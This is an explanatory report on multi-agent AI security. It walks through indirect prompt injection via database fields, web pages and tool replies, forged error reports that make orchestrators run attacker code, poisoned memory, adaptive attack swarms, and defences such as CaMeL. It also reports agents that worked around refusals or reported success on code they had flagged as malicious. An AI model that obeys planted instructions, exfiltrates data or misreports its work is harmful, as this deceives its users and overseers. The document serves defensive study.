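# Security of multi-agent AI systems against deception, data poisoning and cascading failures

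## How systems of AI agents work and why they fail differently from ordinary software

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that it can plan, use tools and act on the results. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that exchange messages, share data or hand tasks to one another. Security research on these systems covers attackers who deceive an agent through the material it reads or plant false data in what agents store. It covers accidents just as much, because mistakes and attacks spread in the same way, when one agent writes something and another acts on it.

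In mid-2026, few organisations were building systems of deliberately linked agents, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's AI Safety Institute based on consultations with insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups. The main exception was programming, where commercial coding tools already start several worker agents and give each a part of the job. The scarcity of linked systems is one reason so much of the evidence on multi-agent security comes from small test systems rather than businesses.

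### The parts of an agent

Reid and colleagues divide an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The harness is the program that runs the loop, and the scaffold is the extra software that gives the model access to tools, files and memory. Suppose someone asks an agent which invoices are overdue. The harness sends the model the question and a description of each available tool. The model returns text that names a tool, such as a database search, and the values to search for. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, whose next output may be another search or an answer. This loop of planning, acting and observing repeats until the model's output marks the job as done. A program that calls a language model at fixed points in a fixed order is not an agent under this definition.

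The model keeps nothing between calls. Within a task, the harness creates the appearance of memory by resending the growing text with each call. That text has a maximum length, and when it runs over, the harness has to cut or summarise it. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026) warn in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* that this may remove the safety rules at the top. Memory that lasts between sessions needs a separate store, often a database that finds passages by similarity of meaning. The harness fetches passages that seem relevant and adds them to the model's text.

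### How agents connect

Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent can affect another as a link. Many systems have an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents. Agents can also send each other messages directly, or interact only by reading and writing the same files. Shared files are easy to overlook as links. Two employees' assistants that edit the same calendar form a multi-agent system, even if nobody in the company meant to build one.

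The pattern of who receives whose messages is the system's topology. Three shapes come up again and again:

```
chain:   A --> B --> C --> D

star:        B
             |
         C---A---D
             |
             E

mesh:    A-----B
         | \ / |
         | / \ |
         C-----D
```

In a chain, each agent works on what the previous one passed along, so the last agent may never receive the original material. In a star, everything goes through a hub, which makes the hub the best place to check messages and the agent whose loss does the most damage. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a supervisor agent holds the credentials that the agents for individual services need. In a full mesh, every agent can reach every other, so ten agents have 45 links, compared with nine in a chain or a star.

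In a small office system, for example, a sales manager asks an orchestrator to remind every customer who has an overdue invoice. The orchestrator passes the search to a database agent, which has a login for the customer database. It then passes the resulting list to a notification agent, which can send email outside the company in the company's name. The orchestrator has neither the login nor the mail account. After each job, it writes a note on how the job went to a memory store that all three agents read. The messages form a star with the orchestrator at the hub, but the memory store adds a second route that a diagram of the star would omit. Nobody outside the company can message the agents, but customers can edit a few fields of their own records, such as the delivery notes, and one of the agents will read that text.

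### What the two main protocols carry

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting an agent to its tools and data. Its *Architecture overview* calls the application that runs the model the host. The host opens one client for each server, a program that offers tools, readable resources and prompt templates. It collects the tool lists from all its servers into one registry that the model can access. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and an input format. Results can come back as plain text, as in the documentation's example of a short report on the weather in San Francisco.

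The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions. Each request now carries its own protocol version and client identity. It also names the tool it calls in a header, which a checkpoint along the way can read without opening the message. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy, consent and user authorisation, while each client maintains the boundary between its server and the others. This boundary is between connections, so once replies from a payroll server and a public web search are both in the same model's text, the protocol no longer separates them. The overview leaves each application to decide how to manage that text.

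The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, covers the other kind of connection, where one agent delegates work to another. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces it to four objects. An Agent Card is a file in which an agent's provider states what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. A Task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state. A Message carries text, files or structured data, and an Artifact is whatever the task produced. The agent receiving the work is opaque to the client, which sees its card and the states of the task but never its tools, memory, model or plan. An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also aimed to let agents from different vendors cooperate without access to each other's internal state. This is a sensible commercial arrangement, but it means that the delegating agent starts from the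 other agent's self-description, which Ghumare compares in part to product copy, and cannot inspect how the result was produced.

### Where the assumptions of ordinary software stop holding

Most security frameworks assume that a program has a fixed control flow and clear trust boundaries, and that it keeps no state between runs. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a response to a request for information from the US standards agency NIST, argues that multi-agent systems break all of these assumptions. This is somewhat overstated, since plenty of ordinary software keeps state and crosses trust boundaries, but the differences are real.

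The deepest difference is in how the two handle input. A well-written database program sends the command and the customer's name through separate channels, so a name that contains command words is still treated as a name. A language model has a single channel, and it receives the user's request, the tool descriptions, web pages and messages from other agents as one run of text. Developers mark the parts and train models to give some of them more weight, but training only makes this behaviour likely, and no mechanism enforces it. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a database entry. This is called indirect prompt injection; in the direct kind, the attacker types to the model. In the office system, a customer could put such instructions in the delivery notes. The database agent might copy the notes into its report, and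 the orchestrator would then receive the instructions as a message from an agent inside the company, with no sign that a customer wrote them. The message lacks provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and what it passed through. How often such an attack succeeds depends on the model and the defences around it.

Models usually choose each next word partly at random, and small changes in wording can shift the outcome, so the same request may lead to different actions on different runs. Because of this non-determinism, passing a test shows that a system can behave well but is weaker evidence that it will. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks on a three-point scale against 193 threats in nine categories. The frameworks covered non-determinism worst, with a mean score of 1.23, below the 2 that the researchers had set as the minimum to expect. The ranking is better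 treated as a rough indication than as a measurement, because a generative model drafted the original list of about 1,700 candidate threats before a certified professional reviewed it.

Ordinary programs often fail with a crash or an error code, and operators have relied on those signals for monitoring for decades. An agent that has gone wrong tends to produce a fluent answer instead. A2A has task states for failure and completion, but "completed" records only that the remote agent reported the job as done. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a forecasting example in which a chain of agents arrived at a confident probability because the later stages never checked whether the evidence from the earlier ones had any substance. Each stage had completed its own task, so monitoring for crashes and error codes would not have detected the problem.

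Restarting an ordinary program clears much of what went wrong in its last run, but an agent with long-term memory may load the fault again. Corrupt records survive a restart in any database, but an agent's memory also contains text that can steer its later actions. Wibowo and Polyzos therefore describe persistent memory as turning a temporary opening for attack into a permanent one. If the office orchestrator stored a note that a certain customer's statements go to a new address, and that address came from a planted instruction, next month's run starts from the false note without any further action by the attacker.

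Finally, delegated work brings authority with it. When the orchestrator hands over a list and a text, the notification agent sends the email from its own account, and nothing in the message shows whether the request came from the manager or from text in a delivery note. Where an agent can create further agents, Reid and colleagues hold that the new ones should generally receive a subset of their parent's permissions. That limits the damage but does not show where a request originated. The tool name in an MCP header does not show this either. A checkpoint can use it to identify an attempt to send an email, but not to trace who or what prompted it.

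### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave this problem its name and described an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

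The user didn't have permission to access that file, but the compiler did, and it used that permission on the user's behalf. Hardy attributed the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to keep them separate. A program that is tricked in this way into using its own authority for someone else is called a confused deputy.

The obvious fixes were inadequate. Checking for the billing file's name inside the compiler would have left other sensitive files exposed. The engineers added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. By Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen logical operators. His solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a resource and permits its use. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler uses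 it to write to that file. A user without access to the billing file has no capability for it to give, and so cannot use the compiler to write to it.

The notification agent in the office system is a deputy like Hardy's compiler, and the Model Context Protocol's *security best practices* list the confused deputy first among attacks, in a form that exploits proxy servers. The agent's case is harder in one respect, because planted text can change what a model tries to do, whereas the compiler's code was correct and lacked only a way to state which authority it meant to use. Capabilities still help because they don't depend on the model getting it right. If each job came with permission to write only to the addresses on the manager's list, a planted instruction could not make the agent send customer data to a stranger, though it could still make the agent send nonsense to real customers.

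### How much goes wrong without an attacker

The best-known count of ordinary failures comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri and colleagues. The researchers closely read 150 traces, which are full logs of what the agents did and wrote, and derived a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure. They then used a language model to apply the taxonomy to 1,642 traces from seven popular frameworks.

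About 44% of the failures came from system design, such as agents disregarding the task's requirements. Another 32% arose between agents, such as when one withheld information another needed, ignored a peer's contribution, or acted against its own stated reasoning. The remaining 24% were failures to check the work properly. In one case, the agents wrote a chess program that passed their checks even though it was broken.

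Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7% across systems. These rates were measured with the GPT-4 series and Claude 3.7, which are now old models, so they should not be read as current. The proportions of different kinds of failure are probably more stable, but this is a guess, because a stronger model might fix some kinds sooner than others. The study does show that a system can fail often, and in many ways, even when every input is honest. Security testers who ignore this baseline will attribute too many failures to the attacker.

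*LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring framework for multi-agent systems, classifies attacks and faults under the same scheme and finds that they share categories. Direct and indirect prompt injection, poisoned memory and hallucination (when a model confidently makes something up) can all appear as an agent drifting from its task, so an operator can't identify the cause from the drift alone. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) is a taxonomy that allows several labels for one failure because several causes often interact. It covers only multi-round exchanges that ended in a wrong answer, so it is less useful for understanding faults that didn't lead to one.

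### Which older principles still apply

A fair amount of established practice carries over. Reid and colleagues point out that human organisations have long coped with imperfect staff by giving each role the fewest permissions it needs, preventing any one person from both initiating and approving a consequential action, maintaining audit trails and checking their suppliers. The office system already partly limits permissions, since the agent that can read the whole database cannot send mail. An audit trail would need to record which message led to each agent's action as well as the action itself, or an investigator would have to reconstruct the chain afterwards.

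Other habits transfer less well. A fault can pass through a set of agents faster than a person can step in, and the threat of dismissal or liability does not deter software. Separation of duties also assumes that the two parties err independently. Companies often run many agents from a single specification, and Reid and colleagues warn that one flaw then appears in every copy. A second agent that approves the first one's payments adds little protection if both run on the same model and read the same planted text.

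## How deceptive content takes control of agents

Text from outside can mislead an agent through hidden instructions that change what it does or false observations that change what it treats as true. False observations can cause even an agent that obeys only its user to do the wrong thing.

Attacks with hidden instructions are called indirect prompt injections. *AutoPI* (2026), a method for testing agents against them, lists web pages, tool results, stored memory and messages from sub-agents as data that a model should treat as inert. But an orchestrator cannot treat its agents' messages as entirely inert, because it has to decide what to do next based on their reports.

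Both kinds of deception could enter the office system through the delivery notes. A customer could hide an instruction in the notes to send the customer list to an outside address. If the database agent included the instruction in its report, the orchestrator might add the job, and the notification agent would send the list. The customer could instead write only a false claim that the sales manager has agreed to a later payment date. The database agent would accurately report what the notes say, the orchestrator would take the customer off the reminder list, and the notification agent would send the remaining reminders. In both cases, the customer never contacts the notification agent, which has the mail account.

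A filter that looks for commands might catch the hidden instruction but not the false payment date, which contains no command. Designing the system to separate instructions from data, which the next section covers, leaves the same gap. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that tamper with an agent's task in simulated organisations, also found that defences did not address some forms of influence. It notes that an attacker can plant content but cannot control whether or when an agent reads it.

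### Hijacking the control flow between agents

An orchestrator decides which agent to call next from status reports, error messages and notes on progress. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) showed in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* that an attacker can forge this information from outside. The attacker publishes a file or web page whose text imitates an error report, and the agent that reads it passes the text on as its result. The text makes it appear that the file could not be opened in the ordinary way and has to be run instead, so the orchestrator gives the file to the agent that executes code.

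The forged report combines both kinds of deception by pairing a directive to run the file with a false observation that the read failed. The false observation makes the directive persuasive, because running the file then looks like the next step in the user's own request. The paper describes the reading agent as a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it turns an outsider's request into what looks like a trusted colleague's output.

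Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT) in a laboratory, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 1.5 models. They ran each combination of framework, model, error format and user request ten times. A malicious web page led the systems to run the attacker's code in 45% to 64% of trials, depending on the framework and orchestrator. These are the paper's averages across models, and simple means of its per-model rates are higher, at 49% to 77%. Three injection templates from earlier research succeeded in at most 1% of trials. Those templates had therefore stopped working against these systems, but other injections might still succeed.

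When a user openly asked for the malicious code to be run, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it. Under the hijacking attack, systems built on GPT-4o ran it in 58% to 90% of trials. The model's training against harmful requests was working, but the request no longer looked harmful when it reached the model.

Success rates depended heavily on the set-up. Attacks using a malicious file already on the user's machine succeeded in 58% to 77% of trials with AutoGen and CrewAI, but in only 3% with MetaGPT. In AutoGen, attacks using a page that held both the forged report and the malicious program succeeded about a fifth of the time. All the models date from 2024, so these rates are out of date.

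Refusals by individual agents did not always stop the system. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent declined to write malicious code. The file agent then wrote some, with a warning not to execute it, and the code-running agent executed it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and put warnings in it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code. Trying another route after a failure makes an orchestrator useful in ordinary work, but it also leads the orchestrator to treat a refusal as a failure to work around.

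In July 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits released a set of demonstrations based on this attack. Its *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* classes the attack as a variant of prompt injection, whereas Triedman and colleagues consider it a separate threat. Both sources agree that protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the system. The demonstrations don't include success rates, so they show that the attack can work but not how often it does.

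The simplest demonstration uses Google's Agent Development Kit and has an orchestrator, a browsing agent and a code-running agent. The user asks for a summary of a page, and the page causes the browsing agent to delegate to the code-running agent, which has far more power over the machine. A second demonstration starts from a malicious tool with a reassuring name, and a third from a stored preference that outlasts the page it came from (a later section covers stored attacks). In a fourth, the agents form a loop because the code-running agent can create web pages that the browsing agent can visit, so an attack on one produces new input for the other.

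Trail of Bits also built a system in which a model checks web content for attacks, then got past it by putting the attack in the web address. The check was designed on the assumption that malicious text would come from pages. The firm recommends tracking each input's source through the system and using ordinary code, outside any model, to block forbidden sequences such as an unreviewed web page leading to code execution. It also advises developers to ask first whether they need several agents.

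### Tools that return false results

In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied tool replies that contained false information but no hidden instructions. They placed a program between each agent and its tools to alter the tools' replies. They completed more than 11,000 runs with five agents, which used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3. Each agent was allowed ten tool calls per task.

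In one group of experiments, the agents judged whether claims were true, with false passages among the ten that each search returned. Drift, the share of verdicts that were wrong, excluding cases in which the agent declined to judge, was 7.9% without an attack. It rose to 40.2% with one false passage in ten, 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five, so an attacker doesn't need to control most of what an agent reads. False passages in the neutral style of a news agency caused more drift (54.8%) than formal ones full of citations (42.4%) or rumours (36.9%).

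The other group tested navigation. The researchers took a citation network of 9,878 real papers and added invented papers that cited one another in circles. The agents followed references into these loops in 59.1% of runs, compared with none when the invented papers were absent. Once inside, they typically spent about half their steps on the invented papers. This wastes money and time even if the agents never accept a false claim.

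Zhan and colleagues rightly treat Llama 3 as untested rather than robust. It seemed the safest model, entering traps in only 5.6% of runs, but it rarely used the tools properly. It both retrieved a paper and followed a reference in only 8 of 450 runs, and it entered a trap in 7 of those 8. Any security benchmark has the same problem if it credits an agent with resisting an attack that the agent was too incompetent to carry out.

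Resistance to false passages did not predict resistance to traps. A statistical model trained to predict success in one kind of attack did little better than chance on the other. The researchers then repeated the main tests on five newer models, with up to 100 scenarios each:

| Agent | Drift with five false passages in ten | Entered a citation trap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
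| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |
| Mean | 42.5% | 72.7% |

Mean drift was lower in the newer models than in the older group, where it was 58.4%. Zhan and colleagues call trap entry essentially unchanged, but that is true only if the older average excludes Llama 3. The newer models seem to have become better at judging claims but not at detecting that they are in a loop.

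In the study, agents wrongly rejected true statements 14.5% of the time when the wording was cautious and 6.8% when it was confident. If this difference is real, an attacker could suppress a true finding by making it sound tentative. This claim has weaker support, though. The per-model percentages suggest about 15 statements in each condition, so the difference probably comes from about five extra errors across all five models.

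The study assumes an attacker who can change what tools return. This is easiest when agents choose among third-party tools or search collections that outsiders contribute to, and harder when they use only a fixed set of trusted interfaces. The study also tested single agents. The danger is probably greater in a team, because a research agent that has accepted a false passage may pass on only its conclusion. The orchestrator would then be unable to see that the conclusion rested on one doubtful page.

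### Fourteen routes into one test system

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) compared ways of getting hidden instructions into a team of agents. Their test system analysed financial documents using an orchestrator and five specialist agents, which retrieved company filings, ran calculations, analysed the results, checked compliance and produced the output. The attacker controlled some of the content the agents processed but none of the agents. An attempt counted as successful if an agent did something outside its permitted role.

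The researchers tried 50 attack texts on each of 14 routes, which they grouped into four categories. Instructions in tool outputs succeeded in 43% of attempts, and poisoned documents were the most effective single route, at 48%. Messages between agents succeeded in 31% of attempts, manipulation of the orchestrator's routing and aggregation in 28%, and direct user input in 19%. Four of the six agents were vulnerable to at least one route, even though their system prompts included instructions to reject unauthorised requests.

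Paul and Nandy then added four defences, first separately and then together:

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Checks on text entering and leaving each agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tool access limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
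| Detection of unusual message patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Overall, the reported success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. The defences added 225 milliseconds to a workflow that took 4.8 seconds, and the classifier that looked for instructions wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless text. The 4.2% figure doesn't quite match the table, where the bottom row averages 3.2% if each route had the same number of attempts. The difference matters little in practice, but it is a reason not to rely on the decimals.

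The table is more useful for showing which defence affects which route. Signing messages did nothing against tool outputs, because the malicious text was already in the document before any agent signed anything. Its large effect on messages between agents is harder to explain, because an honest agent that copies a hidden instruction into its report will sign that report too, and the signature only proves which agent sent it. The provenance records may account for much of this effect, or the test may have delivered many of its attacks as messages without valid signatures. Most injections through tool outputs still succeeded when tools were limited by role, but the limits stopped every attempt in the test to gain access to another role's tools. That may matter more than the injection rate, because it restricts what a deceived agent can do.

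Tests on a single system can show that a route exists and that a defence blocks particular attacks on it, but not how often attacks would succeed on other companies' systems. With 50 attempts, the 48% rate for poisoned documents could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 34% to 62%, so the order of the top few routes could easily change. Paul and Nandy tested three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) and reported the highest rate for each route, which is closer to a worst case than to an average. Most importantly, they refined the attack texts to get past the system prompts, but then tested the defences against a fixed set of texts. An attacker who knew about the four defences would probably succeed more than 4.2% of the time.

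### How current models perform against attackers who adapt

Tests with fixed attacks have overstated safety before. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) notes that the standard collections of injection texts had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Researchers led by Milad Nasr then had a language model revise each attack after seeing how the target responded, which raised the success rate against twelve defences from near zero to over 90%.

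Human attackers also succeeded at first. The security company Gray Swan worked with AI laboratories and the British and American government institutes to run a public competition in which participants tried to hijack agents without the user noticing. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against every model. By autumn 2026, according to Kurakin and colleagues, attacks reused from that competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

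Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested whether the problem was solved. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent has a task in one area, such as booking a tutor, while text in a tool's reply is meant to make the agent call an unrelated tool, such as one that logs a patient's blood pressure. The attacker was a swarm of 16 agents that shared notes, copied one another's best attempts, and had 320 queries to the target in total for each scenario.

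When Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both attacker and target, the target held out in 87% of scenarios through 150 queries and in 66% through all 320. Against the same attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash held out in 34% and 10%, and three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each held out in only 1% by the end. The attacker's strength made a large difference. When Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the swarm instead, it did not break Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario within 150 queries. A developer who tests a model only against last year's attackers could therefore wrongly conclude that it is immune.

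These rates probably overstate the danger to a finished product, because the researchers switched off Google's defences outside the model and chose harmless target actions, which give the model no obvious reason for suspicion. In a smaller test on 80 scenarios from an older benchmark, they left the outside defences of Gemini 3.6 Flash on, and the attacker, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 6 scenarios within 25 queries. This attacker was weaker and had fewer tries, so the defences alone can't account for the lower rate. The main experiment's rates could also understate the danger, because its attacker started each scenario with a fixed list of strategies. When it could use what it learned in one scenario in the next, the resistance of Gemini 3.8 Flash at 150 queries fell to 5%.

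Developers' own system cards tend to test models in a form closer to the product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes the model as the company's most robust to that date on an external injection benchmark. Its tests include the product's fallback, in which a classifier can block a request and send it to an older model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate against attacks typed into the chat and higher rates against attacks that arrive through tools and outside content, the route that matters most for agents.

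Comparing companies' test results is risky even when they use the same outside tester. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which replays 85 recorded agent runs with an injection added. The report advises caution about comparisons because Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models and a recording can behave oddly when replayed on a different model.

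*INFUSE* (2026) is broader, covering 19 models and 41,824 attack runs on long tasks. It found that greater capability did not by itself make a model robust and that models rarely refused an injected instruction openly, so a user can infer very little from the absence of a refusal. A user may not be able to rely on the final answer either. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested defences against jailbreaks on two small models and found that a filter could remove an unsafe final response while the planning, memory or tool steps behind it remained compromised.

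### Why a low rate per attempt can still mean a high risk

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

```
1 - (1 - p)^n
```

If attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate how often repeated attacks succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100 in a Gray Swan benchmark. The formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is close, but 99% for 100. This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. Attacks on the easy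 scenarios succeed early, so most later attempts are made on the hard ones. When success rates vary like this, applying the formula to each scenario and averaging the results always gives a lower figure than applying it to the average rate.

An attacker who learns from earlier attempts has the opposite effect. If the chance of success per query had stayed constant, Gemini 4 Argon's resistance of 87% after 150 queries would imply about 74% after 320. Kurakin and colleagues measured 66%. The gap could be partly luck, since there were only 100 scenarios, but one would expect such a gap if the swarm's later attempts were better than its early ones. The swarm saw the target's responses, which an outsider attacking a stranger's agent usually cannot do. But if the agent runs on a model that anyone can use, the attacker can first practise on a private copy of the set-up.

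An attacker can also get repeated attempts without further work. If an agent reads the same planted page every morning, the attack may succeed on a later day even if it failed at first, because the model's output varies. A single message can also reach many agents. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden text sent to a thousand inboxes, which could compromise any agent that summarises it. If the attack works on one inbox in a thousand, the expected number of compromised agents is one, whether or not the outcomes are independent.

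## Keeping untrusted data separate from instructions

Training and filters make an injected instruction less likely to work, but an attacker who can keep trying may still find one that does. The alternative is to build the agent so that the model choosing the actions never reads the attacker's text. This rules out some attacks whatever their wording, but it restricts what the agent can do. Researchers developed most of these designs for single agents, and the protection can fail when one agent hands work to another.

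### Two models with separate jobs

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can use tools. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the controller stores the summary under a name such as `$VAR2` and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model can then have the summary shown to the user without reading it.

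Willison allowed one exception, for cases where the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check the answer and pass it to the privileged model, because a category name cannot contain an instruction. The privileged model must not receive anything else from the quarantined model, even after other models have processed it.

The design protects the choice of actions but not the values they use. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) gives the example of an assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. Planted text in a calendar entry cannot add a second recipient, but it can change the body of the email. The weakness is worse when the address comes from untrusted text. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the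 meeting notes. An instruction in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the plan then runs as written and sends the document to the attacker.

### CaMeL turns the plan into a program

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) addresses this flaw. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter runs it (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). The interpreter tracks which values derive from which others and tags each value with its source and who may read it. Before a tool call, it checks the tags against a policy. This is a form of information-flow control, the general method of labelling data and carrying the labels through a computation to control where the data may go. In Bob's case, the policy could allow email only to trusted addresses and have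 the system ask the user about any other.

If a single agent did the office system's reminder job, its program might look like this:

```
rows = query_database("customers with overdue invoices")
for row in rows:
    deferred = quarantined_model(
        "Do these notes record an agreed later payment date?",
        row.notes, answer = yes or no)
    if deferred == no:
        send_email(to = row.email, body = reminder(row.amount))
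```

The delivery notes can affect which customers get a reminder, but they cannot make the agent email the customer list to an outsider, because no line of the program does that. This property is called control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines it using a control-flow plan, a program fixed in advance that determines which tools run, and in what order, based on the values that earlier steps return. A system has control-flow integrity if it always follows such a plan and the plan depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can affect which of the planned branches runs but cannot add new ones. A system is "CaMeL-secure" if it also enforces its policies on every tool call.

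*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that work in this line assumes a trustworthy user, planning model and set of tools, so these guarantees don't cover tools that contain malicious code. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that writing and maintaining the policies is a burden, and that users who see too many approval requests may start approving everything.

### Three protected agents and an unsafe handover

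Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether protecting each agent with CaMeL makes the whole system safe. Their test system closely resembles the office example, with an orchestrator, an SQL agent that queries a database, and a notification agent that can send emails and Slack messages. GPT-5.2 served as both the planning and the quarantined model in all three agents, and the researchers set no policies. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack. A planted database entry contained an instruction to send the applicants' details to an outside email address.

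```
database --> SQL agent --> orchestrator --> notification agent
             keeps the     puts a summary   reads the request
             text in a     of it into a     as its user's
             variable      request          instruction
```

The SQL agent's planner wrote a program that ran one query and returned the result, which the planner never saw. The orchestrator's planner also wrote its program in advance. That program called the SQL agent, had the quarantined model summarise the answer, and inserted the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it to Julie. Neither program changed when the planted text was present.

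The notification agent treats any message from the orchestrator as its user's instruction, so its planner read the whole sentence, including what remained of the planted text. It wrote a program to send Julie the Slack message and email the outside address. Every agent had followed a plan based on input it treated as trusted, but the system had sent an email the user never requested. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

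A policy restricting email to company addresses would have stopped this attack, but one based on where the address came from probably would not have, because the notification agent would have recorded the user as the source of the address.

Protecting each agent individually stops attacks that need an agent to act on text from its own tools. In OMNI-Leak, an earlier attack, text planted in public data makes an SQL agent query a private database. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran OMNI-Leak against agents protected by CaMeL, and it failed in all five trials.

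### When individual protection is enough

The formal result covers systems arranged as a tree, in which each agent except the top one has a single parent that calls it like a tool. It makes two assumptions about what agents can do:

1. For any tool an agent has, some instruction makes the agent call the tool and return the result.
2. For any two of its tools, including child agents, some instruction makes the agent call the first and use the result in its input to the second. The two may be the same tool.

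Under these assumptions, a system with two or more agents and a tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity, even if each agent has it individually.

The proof starts from the agent with the untrusted tool. If that agent has a child, some instruction makes it call the tool and put the result into a request to the child. If it has no child, it must have a parent, and some instruction makes the parent call the agent, receive the untrusted result and include it in a second request to the agent. In both cases, a planner reads untrusted text as its user's instruction. Even an orchestrator with a single web-reading assistant is therefore exposed.

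The assumptions are mild, since an agent that could not use the result of one step in the next would be of little use. But the conclusion establishes only that some possible instruction lets untrusted data influence a plan. It does not show that users often give such instructions or that the model will obey the planted text.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

Peters-Gill and colleagues propose a remedy called Multi-CaMeL, which splits each request between agents into two parts. The receiving agent's planner reads the instruction in the `message` but cannot see the named values in the `variables`. In the example, the orchestrator would put the request to send the attached summary to Julie on Slack in the message, and the summary itself in a variable. The notification agent's planner would write a program that fetches the variable by name and sends it, so any instruction planted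 in the summary would reach Julie as ordinary text.

The interpreter enforces the split by blocking any request whose message depends on a tool's output. It also preserves the tags on values that pass between agents, so that policies can apply to the whole system. Because every planner reads only trusted text, replacing each call to an agent with that agent's program produces a single plan for the system that untrusted data cannot extend. The blocking rule is stricter than necessary, because it also blocks requests that depend on the output of trustworthy tools.

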